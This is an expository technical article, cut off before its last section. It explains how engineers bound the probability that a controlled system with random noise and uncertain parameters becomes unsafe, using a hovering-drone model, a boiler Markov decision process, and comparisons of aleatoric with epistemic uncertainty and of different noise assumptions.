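# Safety guarantees for systems with random dynamics and uncertain parameters

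## System models and safety probabilities

In control engineering and computer science, a safety guarantee is a proved bound on the probability that a system enters a dangerous state within a stated time. Engineers seek such bounds for aircraft, pacemakers, cars and robots because a failure can kill and testing cannot cover every situation. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes how technical standards in some industries use safety integrity levels to set an acceptable probability or rate of failure. It also describes an early project that checked two airbag designs against such standards by calculating their failure probabilities.

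A proof that an airbag is safe applies to a mathematical model of the airbag, not to the device itself. The model is uncertain in at least two ways: its behaviour over time is partly random, and its builders know some of its parameters only roughly.

### The general model

Time advances in steps k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The state x(k) collects the quantities that describe the system at step k, such as the position and speed of a car. The control input u(k) is whatever an operator or a computer can set at that step, for instance the thrust of a motor. A controller, or policy, is a rule that maps the current state to an input, and the rule may change from one step to the next. The unsafe set contains every state that counts as a failure, and the horizon T is the number of steps that the guarantee covers. One equation ties these together:

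x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), θ, w(k))

The dynamics function f determines how one state leads to the next. The process noise w(k) is a new random disturbance at every step, such as a gust of wind. The parameter θ is a quantity that stays fixed during a run, or changes slowly, such as a mass or a weight in a neural network. Engineers call the uncertainty from w(k) aleatoric and the uncertainty about θ epistemic. Within a single run, independent gusts partly cancel because they push in different directions, while a wrong value of θ has a consistent effect at every step.

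*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same equation and adds a second one for the sensors, with its own measurement noise. *Nonlinear System Identification* (Schoukens and Ljung, 2019) distinguishes process noise, which changes how the system evolves, from measurement noise, which changes only the reading. This distinction holds as long as nothing acts on the reading. If a controller responds to a faulty altitude signal, the sensor's error produces a wrong input and therefore a different next state.

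### A drone that holds its altitude

Suppose a drone should hover at a fixed height. Its state x(k) is a single number, the actual height minus the desired height in metres, which a perfect altimeter reads once a second. The controller orders a climb or descent that would remove a fifth of the error, u(k) = −0.2 x(k). The next error is then

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + θ + w(k) = 0.8 x(k) + θ + w(k)

The noise w(k) is the push of the wind during that second. It follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, independently each second, so about two gusts in three move the drone by less than 10 cm. The offset θ comes from a misjudged mass. The flight computer sets the hovering thrust for the mass it has stored. If the real drone is heavier, the thrust is too low and the drone sinks a little further each second than the controller ordered, which makes θ negative.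 An error of 1 m or more in either direction is unsafe.

This example simplifies a drone so that readers can check it by hand. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2022) uses a fuller model that tracks position and velocity, for a drone whose mass is between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. In that model, the mass scales the effect of every input instead of only adding a constant, so the lightest drone gains two-thirds more speed than the heaviest from the same thrust.

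With θ and all the gusts set to zero, the error shrinks by a fifth each second, so x(k) = 0.8ᵏ x(0). A drone that starts 0.9 m too high is 0.72 m too high after one second, 0.58 m after two, and less than 10 cm after ten. A drone that starts inside the safe band never leaves it. In Schoellig and colleagues' terms, the target height is asymptotically stable, meaning that small initial errors stay small and shrink toward zero. A stable system can still be unsafe if it overshoots into an unsafe state on its way to rest, but this one never overshoots.

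Putting the two terms back and applying the equation k times gives

x(k) = 0.8ᵏ x(0) + θ (1 + 0.8 + … + 0.8ᵏ⁻¹) + w(k−1) + 0.8 w(k−2) + … + 0.8ᵏ⁻¹ w(0)

The starting error fades as before. The sum that multiplies θ approaches 5, so an offset of 5 cm per second settles into a standing error of 25 cm. Even without wind, an offset of 25 cm per second carries a drone that started at the right height out of the safe band in the eighth second. The remaining terms are the accumulated gusts, with recent ones weighted most heavily. Since the controller alone would bring every safe start back to the target, all the risk comes from θ and w.

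### Physical and learned models

One way to obtain f is to derive it from known physical laws. *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives Newton's law for moving devices and Kirchhoff's laws for electric circuits as the typical cases. The parameters of such a model represent physical quantities. For example, m in a drone's equations is its mass, and weighing the drone can narrow the range of possible values.

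The other way to build a model is to fit it to recorded data. An engineer picks a flexible family of functions, such as neural networks, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the predicted next states match the recorded ones. The weights serve as θ. There may be thousands of them, and usually none corresponds to anything an instrument could measure.

Most working models fall between fully specified and fully learned. *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data* (2026) describes three common categories: white-box models specify the internal mechanism, grey-box models fix part of the structure and learn the rest from data, and black-box models learn only how outputs follow from inputs. A popular grey-box design, which Schoellig and colleagues use as their general form, adds a learned correction to a nominal model based on prior knowledge. The drone equation is also a grey-box model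 if its designers know the factor 0.8 from the controller and have to estimate θ from flights.

For someone who must judge a guarantee, the main difference between physical models and models fitted to data is how well they extrapolate. Schoukens and Ljung warn that samples of a complicated nonlinear function give no information about it outside the region they cover, and that users should avoid extrapolating unless physical insight supplies the function's shape there. This is a particular problem for safety, because the log of a drone that normally flies well contains mostly errors below 30 cm, while a safety proof depends on how the drone behaves at 90 cm. Physical models extrapolate better, but they are also incomplete, because their builders leave out effects such as turbulence close to the ground. Schoukens and Ljung note that no model describes the true system perfectly.

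*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys "direct" methods, which derive guarantees from recorded runs without an explicit model. These methods still need assumptions, since a finite set of recordings cannot contain every behaviour of the system.

### The safety probability

Fix a controller, a starting state, a value of θ and a horizon T. The safety probability is

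P(x(k) lies outside the unsafe set for every k = 0, 1, …, T)

where the probability runs over the process noise and nothing else. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, define it in this way and, where several starting states are possible, take the lowest value among them. One minus the safety probability is the probability of reaching the unsafe set at some point up to the horizon. A single bad second spoils the run, even if the drone recovers at once.

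The definition gives one safety probability for each value of θ. Over a minute's flight from the correct height, the drone's safety probability is very close to 1 if θ is 0 and very close to 0 if θ is 0.25. A single safety probability is therefore not enough to describe a drone whose mass nobody has checked. Badings and colleagues instead ask for a threshold that the probability meets for every admissible value of θ.

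The safety probability depends just as much on the time horizon. Gaussian gusts have no maximum size, so even a drone at exactly the right height, with θ = 0, has a chance of about 10⁻²³ of being blown a metre off in the next second. The chance is greater from any other height. The safety probability over T seconds is therefore at most (1 − 10⁻²³)^T, which tends to zero as T grows. Laurenti and Lahijanian state the general rule that the safety probability over an infinite horizon is zero unless the safe set contains a region that the system never leaves once inside. Real wind does have a maximum strength, and a risk of 10⁻²³ per second is negligible in practice. Still, a claim that a system with Gaussian noise is "99.9% safe" has no definite meaning unless it specifies a time horizon.

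According to Laurenti and Lahijanian, computing the exact safety probability is generally intractable even for simple linear systems with noise, so practical methods prove a lower bound instead.

### Markov chains and Markov decision processes

The calculation is easy when the system has only a few states. For example, a boiler might be normal, hot or burst, with transitions once a minute. When it is hot, the operator can vent it slowly or quench it with cold water, which cools it at once but strains the metal. The probabilities below are invented.

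| Current state | Action | Next: normal | Next: hot | Next: burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | wait | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Hot | vent | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Hot | quench | 0.88 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Burst | none | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and a probability distribution over the next state for every state and action. If the table gave a range in place of each probability, it would describe an interval MDP. "Markov" means that the distribution depends on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines a Markov chain as the special case with one choice per state. If the operator always vents, the only choice in the table is removed and the MDP becomes a Markov chain.

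Working backwards from the horizon gives the safety probability. With one minute left, a hot boiler survives with probability 0.9 if the operator vents it and 0.88 if the operator quenches it, so venting is better. With two minutes left, venting gives a survival probability of at most 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85, because the boiler may stay hot and be at risk again in the last minute. Quenching gives 0.88 × 1 = 0.88, so it is now better. For a boiler that starts out normal and must last three minutes, the best policy therefore quenches a hot boiler if two minutes remain and vents it if one remains. This policy has a safety probability of 0.979, compared with 0.976 for always venting and 0.977 for always quenching. Badings and colleagues note that for interval MDPs with a finite horizon, too, a policy that depends only on the current state may not be optimal.

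Volk and colleagues explain that software for such models, known as probabilistic model checkers, can check whether some policy reaches a given safety probability or whether every policy does. For the boiler, the best policy gives a safety probability of 0.979 and the worst gives 0.973, so an engineer who does not trust the operator can still claim at least 0.973.

The drone's height is continuous, so it does not fit directly into such a table. An analyst can divide the range of heights into small intervals and treat each as a state. Because of the wind, a drone in one interval may be in any of several others a second later. Samari and colleagues explain that this is why finite versions of noisy systems are usually MDPs, or Markov chains if there is nothing to control.

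### What "formal" means

A formal guarantee is a theorem about a model. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) writes the general form as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that the model M has the property P in the environment E. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) names the same three ingredients as the inputs to a verification tool, which returns yes or no and usually backs up a no with a counterexample, a run that violates the property. For a system with random dynamics, the task becomes computing or bounding a probability. Seshia et al. also count some simulation methods that only search for violations as formal verification, but a guarantee requires verification in the narrower sense, which includes a proof.

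The drone already has one. If θ and w are zero and the starting error is below 1 m, then each error is 0.8 times the one before, so every later error is below 1 m too. That is a complete formal proof of safety for all time. It is also nearly useless, because it assumes a perfectly known mass and no wind. A guarantee worth having for this drone would rest on a longer list:

- the factor 0.8 is right at every height within the safe band, including close to its edges;
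- each second's gust is independent of the last and Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1;
- θ stays constant during the flight and lies in some stated range;
- the altimeter reads the height exactly;
- the flight starts from a stated height and lasts no longer than the horizon.

Wind that blows steadily upward for ten seconds breaks the second assumption. The theorem remains true, but it no longer applies to that flight.

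The assumptions have to be checked separately from the proof. Wing points out that this check can be circular for machine-learned models, because the assumptions about future data may be the same ones used to build the model. She suggests testing them by independent statistical means. Seshia and colleagues want assumptions that the system can monitor while it runs. They also insist that the model include any uncertainty in learned parameters, so that the proof has to account for it. On the drone, a monitor could average the height error over about a minute. An average that stays near 25 cm suggests an offset of about 5 cm per second, and if the stated range for θ excludes that value, the guarantee no longer covers the flight.

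## Listing the sources of uncertainty and sorting them

The drone equation has two unknowns, the gusts w(k) and the offset θ. A real aircraft or car has many more, and its builders may not have thought of all of them. Producing or judging a guarantee therefore starts with a list of the sources of uncertainty. Leaving a source off the list amounts to assuming in the proof that it is zero.

### The inventory

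Most lists begin with process noise. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that accelerates under a fixed force but reaches a slightly different speed on every attempt, because of many small effects that nobody can determine accurately enough.

Sensor noise affects the motion only through the controller, but it can still cause a crash. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey et al., 2023) describes one-tenth-scale racing cars that steer by LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. An earlier team had trained controllers for these cars in a simulator and proved them safe there. On a real track, the cars had a number of accidents because metal surfaces reflected some of the beams, producing false gaps in the LiDAR readings. Covering these surfaces made accidents much rarer.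 Such errors are not independent across time steps, since a reflective panel can produce the same false gap each time the car passes it at the same angle.

The initial state is uncertain too. Waite and colleagues handle this by requiring safety from every state in a given starting set. For the drone, the starting error matters mainly in the first few seconds. If θ is zero and the drone starts 0.9 m too high, its chance of being outside the safe band is about 0.26% after one second, about 0.05% after two, and less than one in ten million after ten.

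Measured physical parameters, such as the drone's mass, have errors from the instrument or from manufacturing tolerances. Learned parameters have errors from the training data, but these errors are easy to overlook because the numbers in a trained network look exact.

Seshia and colleagues address learned parameters in a passage about human drivers. An engineer can fit a driver model to recorded behaviour, for example by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their actions. The model's accuracy depends on the amount and quality of the data and on the features that the designer chose by hand. Seshia and colleagues therefore demand that uncertainty in learned parameters be "a first-class entity in the model". In practice, θ has to remain an unknown with its own range or distribution throughout the calculation of the final bound.

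Treating the best estimate of θ as exact can greatly understate the risk. Suppose test flights give a best estimate of zero for the drone's offset, with an uncertainty of 0.1 m per second (one standard deviation). If θ is set to zero, the chance that the drone is outside the safe band at a given second late in the flight is about 2 in a billion. If the uncertainty is included, the chance is about 5.8%, as calculated below.

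The behaviour of people and other agents is harder to model. Engineers who verify computer chips often assume the environment can do anything that a few constraints permit. Seshia and colleagues expect this approach to produce too many false alarms to be useful for a car in rush-hour traffic. They add that it may be impossible even to name all the variables that matter. Human behaviour is also partly random, such as a driver's reaction time, which varies each time they brake, and partly persistent, such as a habit of following too closely that lasts for the whole journey.

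Some parameters drift slowly after the engineer has measured them, as when propellers wear or batteries age. Some systems also keep learning in service, and Seshia and colleagues conclude that verification must either allow for future changes in the learner or be repeated as the system changes. Detecting drift is a task for monitors on the real system.

Model error remains even if every parameter has its best possible value. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) separates two ways in which a fitted model can be wrong. The chosen family of functions may not contain the truth (model uncertainty), or the algorithm may have picked the wrong member of the family for lack of data (approximation uncertainty). More data reduces only approximation uncertainty. The drone equation may be subject to model uncertainty because it adds the same θ at every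 height. If turbulence pushes the drone up only near the ground, no single value of θ is right. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats doubt about the variables, categories and type of model as a separate category, which it calls "ontological" uncertainty.

### Four questions for each entry

Four questions determine how an entry on the list should appear in the model:

- Does the quantity take a new value at each step, or does it keep one value for the whole run?
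- Would more data shrink the uncertainty?
- Do all copies of the system share the same value?
- Is there evidence for how likely the different values are?

For the drone, the answers might look like this.

| Source | New or fixed? | Would more data shrink it? | Same in all copies? | Evidence for likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process noise (gusts) | New each second | No, but data improve the estimate of its spread | Only if the drones fly close together | Wind records |
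| Sensor noise (altimeter) | Jitter is new, a bias stays | Bias yes, jitter no | Bias often | Bench tests |
| Initial state (starting height) | Once per flight | Yes, one accurate reading | No | Earlier flights |
| Measured parameter (mass) | Fixed | Yes, by weighing | If all store the same wrong figure | Often only a tolerance |
| Learned parameter (network weights) | Fixed until retraining | Yes, with data from the right conditions | If all run the same network | Depends on how it was fitted |
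| People (a pilot who takes over) | Reactions vary, habits persist | Partly | Partly | Weak for rare behaviour |
| Slow drift (propeller wear) | Changes over weeks | Only recent data help | Similar under similar use | Maintenance records |
| Model error (ground turbulence) | Depends on the height | Not within the same model | Yes | Usually none |

The engineer can use a probability distribution only if something is known about which values are more likely. Badings, Simão and colleagues consider a car whose mass is somewhere between 950 and 1,050 kg. If nothing indicates which masses are more likely, they see no logical justification for assigning probabilities to them. The engineer can then use the range itself as an uncertainty set. If someone has weighed many such cars, a distribution is justified.

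How a source of uncertainty is sorted affects what kind of protection is possible. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) distinguishes robust methods, which optimize for the worst case in a set of plausible ones, from risk-sensitive methods, which weight outcomes by their likelihood. Robust methods need less evidence, but they may sacrifice performance in nearly every case to improve a very unlikely one.

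### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Engineers and statisticians usually reduce such a table to two categories. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness that the model treats as irreducible, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure of both answers, but can look up only the second in a dictionary.

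For a model with a parameter θ, the two parts have exact definitions. Suppose θ has a probability distribution and x is the height error at some future step. The variance of x then splits into two terms:

Var(x) = E[Var(x | θ)] + Var(E[x | θ])

The aleatoric part, E[Var(x | θ)], is the average spread that would remain if the true θ were known. The epistemic part, Var(E[x | θ]), is the spread in the predicted mean that comes from not knowing θ. Machine-learning researchers often split entropy, another measure of spread, in the same way. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) shows that the right measure depends on the decision being made. Variance is right for predicting a single value under squared error, and entropy is right for predicting a whole distribution under a logarithmic penalty. A safety engineer needs the probability of an unsafe state, so the variance split is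 only an intermediate step.

One quantity can involve both kinds of uncertainty. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that engineers estimate the statistics of wind loads from past records, so their description of the randomness is also uncertain. In the model, the drone's gusts have a standard deviation of 0.1 m. If the true value is 0.12 m and θ is zero, the chance that the drone is outside the band at a given second rises from 2 in a billion to about 6 in ten million, nearly 300 times as high.

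Li and colleagues consider a similar case, a structure that fails when the load exceeds its strength. The strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. If all four numbers are exact, the failure probability is 0.27%. If the mean strength were 45, it would be about 1.0%. Li and colleagues therefore treat the failure probability as a function of the uncertain parameters, and warn that mixing the two kinds of uncertainty can bias the analysis.

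### Does the division depend on the model?

The same quantity can be aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another. Critics object to this, but the definitions in *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) allow for it. Under these definitions, an uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller thinks more data or a better model could reduce it, and aleatory (a variant of aleatoric) otherwise. For example, gusts are aleatoric for a drone that carries only an altimeter. If the drone also had a sensor that measured the wind ahead, part of each gust would become a known input.

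*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict how it lands better than chance. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classification, observes that measuring more features can reduce supposedly irreducible uncertainty. A National Academies Press review of earthquake hazard analysis raises the concern that the amount of epistemic uncertainty depends on which models the analysts select, and questions whether they need to separate it from aleatory uncertainty at all.

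Machine-learning researchers also disagree about model error. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, describes two schools of thought using the example of a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve. One school counts the misfit as aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while the other disagrees because a curved model would remove it. This matters for a safety guarantee because an engineer who treats the misfit as noise will model it as random and independent at each step, although it has the same value every time the system returns to the same state.

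*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are not enough to describe uncertainty. It finds that researchers have used "aleatoric" for three quantities that in general differ: the randomness of the training data, the randomness of the test data, and the average uncertainty that a model's predictions would retain if its parameters were known.

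The sharpest criticism concerns the phrase "more data". Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, describes a case where a hidden coin toss determines the outcome in one region, but all the data come from another region where the coin has no effect. The same problem would arise for a drone if an unknown battery defect mattered only in frost and all test flights took place in summer. Any number of summer flights would leave the engineers completely uncertain about the defect, but a single winter flight would reveal whether the drone had it, if the defect always showed in frost. The usual entropy measure classifies this uncertainty as entirely epistemic, even though more data of the same kind never reduces it. Young proves that no classification can agree with both this measure and the textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data reduces.

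Young's solution is to divide epistemic uncertainty according to whether more of the same data would reduce it or data from a different source is needed. The boundary is gradual in practice. If one test flight in a thousand takes place in frost, a hundred flights will reveal almost nothing about the defect, because probably none of them took place in frost. The table's question about data should therefore be narrowed to whether more data from the conditions that matter for safety would shrink the uncertainty.

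These objections show that the labels depend on the model and on how data are collected. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still consider the distinction useful, mainly because epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on each other, and an analyst who misclassifies an uncertainty may miss this dependence. For example, an error in a drone's stored mass will still be present in ten minutes, while a gust at that time will be unrelated to the current one.

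This reply holds whether θ is called random or an unknown constant. A factory that asks what share of its drones will be safe can regard θ as random, because each new drone has a different value. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* describes reliability this way, as the proportion of many systems in service that meet a requirement, with material properties and loads varying randomly among them. A technician testing a single drone would regard its θ as an unknown constant. Both have to use a model in which each drone's θ stays the same for the whole flight.

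### Fixed and redrawn offsets on the drone

The drone example shows how much the difference matters. Suppose θ varies from drone to drone, with a Gaussian distribution that has mean zero and standard deviation 0.1 m per second. The gusts also have a standard deviation of 0.1 m, so in a single second both disturbances are equally large. After enough time for the starting error to fade, the height error is

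x = θ (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) + w(k−1) + 0.8 w(k−2) + 0.8² w(k−3) + …

The gusts are independent, so their variances add. Each gust's weight has to be squared, which gives

0.1² × (1 + 0.64 + 0.64² + …) = 0.01 / 0.36 = 0.028

The offset is the same number in every second, so its weights add up before the squaring. They sum to 5, and the variance of 5θ is

5² × 0.1² = 0.25

The total variance is 0.278, nine-tenths of it epistemic, and the standard deviation is 0.53 m. The limits of the safe band at ±1 m are 1.90 standard deviations from the mean. A Gaussian quantity is more than that far from its mean with a probability of about 5.8%.

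An engineer who mistakes θ for process noise will draw a new value of it every second. The engineer will then square each weight on θ before adding them, as for the gusts, so θ contributes only 0.028 to the variance. The total variance is then 0.056, which gives a standard deviation of 0.24 m. This puts the limits 4.24 standard deviations away, and the calculated probability of crossing them falls to about 0.002%, which is too low by a factor of about 2,600.

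The size of the error depends on the controller. If the controller leaves a fraction a of the height error after each second, a fixed offset contributes (1 + a)/(1 − a) times as much variance as a redrawn one. For a = 0.8, the factor is 9. For a gentler controller with a = 0.95, it is 39, because the effect of a constant push accumulates for longer.

An offset that drifts slowly falls between a fixed offset and independent gusts. Suppose its standard deviation is still 0.1 m per second, but it changes gradually, with a correlation of 0.9 between one second and the next. It then contributes a variance of 0.17, and the chance of being outside the band is about 2.5%. So even a disturbance that persists for about ten seconds is much closer to a fixed offset than to independent gusts. The same calculation applies to wind that blows steadily for several seconds, so assuming that gusts are independent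 requires separate evidence.

These percentages are for a single second, but a guarantee usually covers a whole flight. In a one-minute flight that starts at the correct height, the chance of leaving the band at some point is at most 60 × 0.0022%, or 0.13%, if the offset is redrawn every second. If the offset is fixed, the chance is at least 5.8%, because that is the chance of being outside the band in the last second alone. An engineer who treated a fixed offset as redrawn could derive a failure bound of 0.2% without any mathematical error, but the real failure rate would be at least 29 times that bound.

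The average of 5.8% also conceals large differences between drones:

| Offset θ, up or down | Standing error | Chance of being outside at a given second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 in a billion |
| 5 cm per second | 25 cm | 3 in a million |
| 10 cm per second | 50 cm | 0.13% |
| 15 cm per second | 75 cm | 6.7% |
| 20 cm per second | 1 m | 50% |
| 25 cm per second | 1.25 m | 93% |

About two-thirds of the drones have an offset below 10 cm per second and contribute almost nothing to the average. The roughly 4.6% with an offset above 20 cm per second spend more than half their time outside the band and account for about three-fifths of the total risk.

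For the same reason, repeated flights of one drone are weak evidence about the others. Rigter notes that the fluctuations between runs average out when a system runs many times. A single drone's offset does not average out over its flights. A drone that is outside the band now has about a 60% chance of being outside it an hour later. If θ were redrawn every second, that chance would remain 0.002%.

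### Failures in a fleet

So far each drone has had its own θ, but many errors are common to a whole fleet. A manufacturer may switch to a heavier battery and forget to update the stored mass, or install the same learned controller on every drone. All the drones then have the same unknown offset.

Suppose an operator sends up two drones so that one can take over if the other fails. They fly far enough apart for their gusts to be independent. Each is outside the safe band at a given second with a probability of 5.8%. If their offsets are independent, both are outside at once with a probability of 5.8% × 5.8%, or about 0.33%, so the backup reduces the risk by a factor of 17. If they share one offset θ, the probability is about 3.5%, and the backup reduces the risk by a factor of only 1.7, because whatever made the first drone fail probably affects the second too.

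The contrast is greater for ten drones:

| At a given second | Separate offsets | One shared offset |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of drones outside | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Chance that at least one is outside | 45% | 14% |
| Chance that all ten are outside | 4 in 10 trillion | 1.4% |

A shared offset leaves the average number of failures unchanged and makes it less likely that any drone fails, but when failures occur, they tend to affect many drones together. An operator who loses only money when a drone fails may not mind. A 1.4% chance that all ten fail together may be unacceptable to an operator whose drones fly over a crowd or who needs some of them to stay in the air.

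In real fleets, part of the offset usually comes from a common cause and part from differences between individual drones. If the two parts have equal variance, the height errors of two drones have a correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.9 for a fully shared offset and zero for separate ones. However the offset divides, the chance that both drones are outside at a given second is at most 5.8%, and the chance that at least one is outside is at most 11.6%. An engineer needs evidence that the two offsets are independent to use the lower figure of 0.33% for both drones being outside.

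## Modelling random evolution

The drone's risk figures so far all assume that the gusts w(k) are Gaussian, equally strong at every height and independent from one second to the next. Engineers can choose other assumptions, which hardly change how the model describes an ordinary second of flight but can change the probability of a dangerous one by a factor of millions.

### Additive Gaussian noise

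According to *Small and Large Scale Fluctuations in Atmospheric Wind Speeds*, most technical and meteorological work assumes that wind fluctuations are Gaussian. This is reasonable because a sum of many small independent pushes is approximately Gaussian whatever the distribution of each push. It is also convenient because the mean and variance specify the whole distribution. In a linear model such as the drone's, Gaussian gusts also make every later height error Gaussian, so a standard table gives the risk.

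With θ = 0, the variance of the drone's height error settles at 0.028, a standard deviation of about one sixth of a metre. The unsafe level of 1 m is therefore about six standard deviations from the mean, and a Gaussian quantity is at least that far from its mean with a probability of about 2 in a billion.

This figure depends almost entirely on the shape of the distribution's tail, where the argument about many small pushes is weakest. Suppose the engineer knows only that the gusts are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1 m. The expected squared error next second is then 0.64 times the present one plus 0.01, so it still settles at 0.01/0.36 = 0.028. Schoellig and colleagues call a system "mean-square bounded" if its expected squared error stays finite in the long run, and the drone has this property with or without Gaussian gusts. Chebyshev's inequality turns the variance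 into a bound on the risk:

P(|x| ≥ c) ≤ Var(x) / c²

For c = 1 m, the upper bound on the probability that the drone is outside the safe band at a given second is 2.8%, which is 14 million times the Gaussian figure.

The higher figure is not unreasonably cautious. If the air is still except for one second in 169, when a gust moves the drone 1.3 m up or down with equal chance, the disturbance in each second also has mean zero and standard deviation 0.1 m. Each gust puts the drone outside the band for two seconds, so the drone is outside about 1.2% of the time.

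Real wind lies somewhere between these extremes. *On the statistics of wind gusts* measures gusts as changes in wind speed over a short interval, and finds one size of strong gust to be about a million times as probable as under a Gaussian distribution with the same standard deviation. *Small and Large Scale Fluctuations in Atmospheric Wind Speeds* finds that the tails stay roughly exponential over longer intervals, so very strong gusts remain much more probable than under a Gaussian. In idealized turbulence, which behaves the same in every direction, the changes become close to Gaussian over those intervals. The factor of a million applies to changes in wind speed and does not carry over directly to displacements of the drone. Still, an engineer who claims a probability of 2 in a billion needs evidence about very rare gusts, which a good fit to ordinary gusts does not provide.

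### Noise whose size varies

One explanation for heavy tails is that the wind is Gaussian at any given time but its strength changes. *Is the Weibull distribution really suited for wind statistics modeling* (2012) uses this idea to model heavy tails in a weather station's wind records. Suppose the drone's gusts have a standard deviation of 20 cm on one day in ten and 8.2 cm on the other days. The variance over all days is still 0.01, but the chance of being outside the band at a given second is about 0.027%, more than 100,000 times the original figure. Nearly all of this risk falls on the windy days, when the chance is 0.27%, so a guarantee for flights on those days has to use 0.27%.

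The size of the noise can also depend on the state. The engineer then replaces w(k) with s(x(k)) w(k), where s sets the strength of the gusts at each height. This suits a drone that meets stronger turbulence when it strays from the right height. For example, if the variance of a gust is 0.01 + 0.03x², its standard deviation doubles from 10 cm at the right height to 20 cm at the edge of the band. The standard deviation of the height error rises only from 16.7 to 17.4 cm, which an engineer could easily miss in a flight log. But a drone that is 0.8 m too high now has a 1.8% chance of leaving the band in the next second, compared with 0.016% for constant noise.

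### Bounded noise

An engineer can also assume only that every gust lies within some limit, without assigning probabilities. Schoellig and colleagues call this the robust setting, in which w(k) can include model error as well as outside disturbances. A proof in this setting holds for every sequence of gusts within that limit.

The drone is safe for all time if its error starts below 1 m and no gust adds more than 20 cm, because the error shrinks to less than 0.8 m and the gust cannot bring it back to 1 m. If the drone also has an offset of 5 cm per second, the gusts must stay within 15 cm. The proof does not require independent gusts, so it also covers wind that blows at full strength in one direction for an hour.

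The limit is hard to justify. Gaussian gusts with a standard deviation of 10 cm exceed 20 cm about once every 22 seconds. If the engineer can defend only a limit of 30 cm, the proof fails, because five gusts of that size in the same direction carry the drone from the correct height to the edge of the band. The engineer then has to use probabilities again, but the limit still helps. Bennett's inequality, a refinement of Chebyshev's for sums of bounded independent terms, gives the third line of this table.

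| Assumption beyond independence, mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 cm | Chance of being outside at a given second |
|---|---|
| Gusts are Gaussian | 2 in a billion |
| No gust exceeds 20 cm | 0 |
| No gust exceeds 30 cm | At most 0.7% |
| None | At most 2.8% |

Casablanca, Schön and colleagues (2025) point out in *LUCID* that unbounded noise generally rules out a yes-or-no answer about safety. The system is instead safe with a probability below 1.

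### Stochastic differential equations

Wind pushes a drone continuously, not once a second. A stochastic differential equation describes such motion. Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, uses the standard form:

dx = a(x, t) dt + σ(x, t) dW

The drift a is the rate at which the state would change without noise, including the effect of the controller's action. The diffusion σ sets the strength of the noise. W is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose changes over separate time intervals are independent and Gaussian, with variance equal to the length of the interval. Over a short time h, the drift moves the state by about a·h, and the noise adds a random change with standard deviation σ√h.

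With θ = 0, the equation dx = −0.223 x dt + 0.111 dW gives the same one-second behaviour as the original drone model. In a hundredth of a second, the controller lowers a drone that is half a metre too high by about 1 mm on average, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 1 cm. The noise has the larger effect over such short times, but this reverses over longer ones.

This form fits physical laws, which usually describe rates of change. It also includes brief excursions between altimeter readings, so the drone leaves the band about eight times as often in the continuous model as in the one-second model, although both rates are tiny. The equation still relies on assumptions about tails and independence, because the changes in W are Gaussian and independent by definition.

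### Transition probabilities without a noise formula

Some random behaviour has no natural noise term. The boiler in the earlier example was modelled by a table of probabilities for its next state, without specifying the random quantity that made it burst. *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes* (Tkachev and Abate, 2012) explains how such transition probabilities relate to models with a noise term. If the next state is f(x, w), where x is the current state and w is independent, identically distributed noise, then the probability of moving from x into any set A is the probability that f(x, w) lies in A. Conversely, for any given transition probabilities there are, under mild conditions, a function and noise of this kind that reproduce them.

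With Gaussian gusts, the drone's chance of leaving the band in the next second is 0.26% from a height of 0.9 m and 0.016% from 0.8 m. If an analyst treats all heights between 0.8 and 0.9 m as one cell, the chance of leaving the band from that cell is an interval from 0.016% to 0.26%. Samari and colleagues describe interval MDPs built from such intervals.

Transition probabilities suit sources of randomness such as a human pilot, whose reactions an engineer can count but not easily express in a formula. A noise formula, however, links the states, so an engineer can also use gusts recorded at the right height to calculate the risk at 0.9 m. Without it, each state needs its own evidence, and the states next to the unsafe set have the least.

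### A set of distributions around the observed samples

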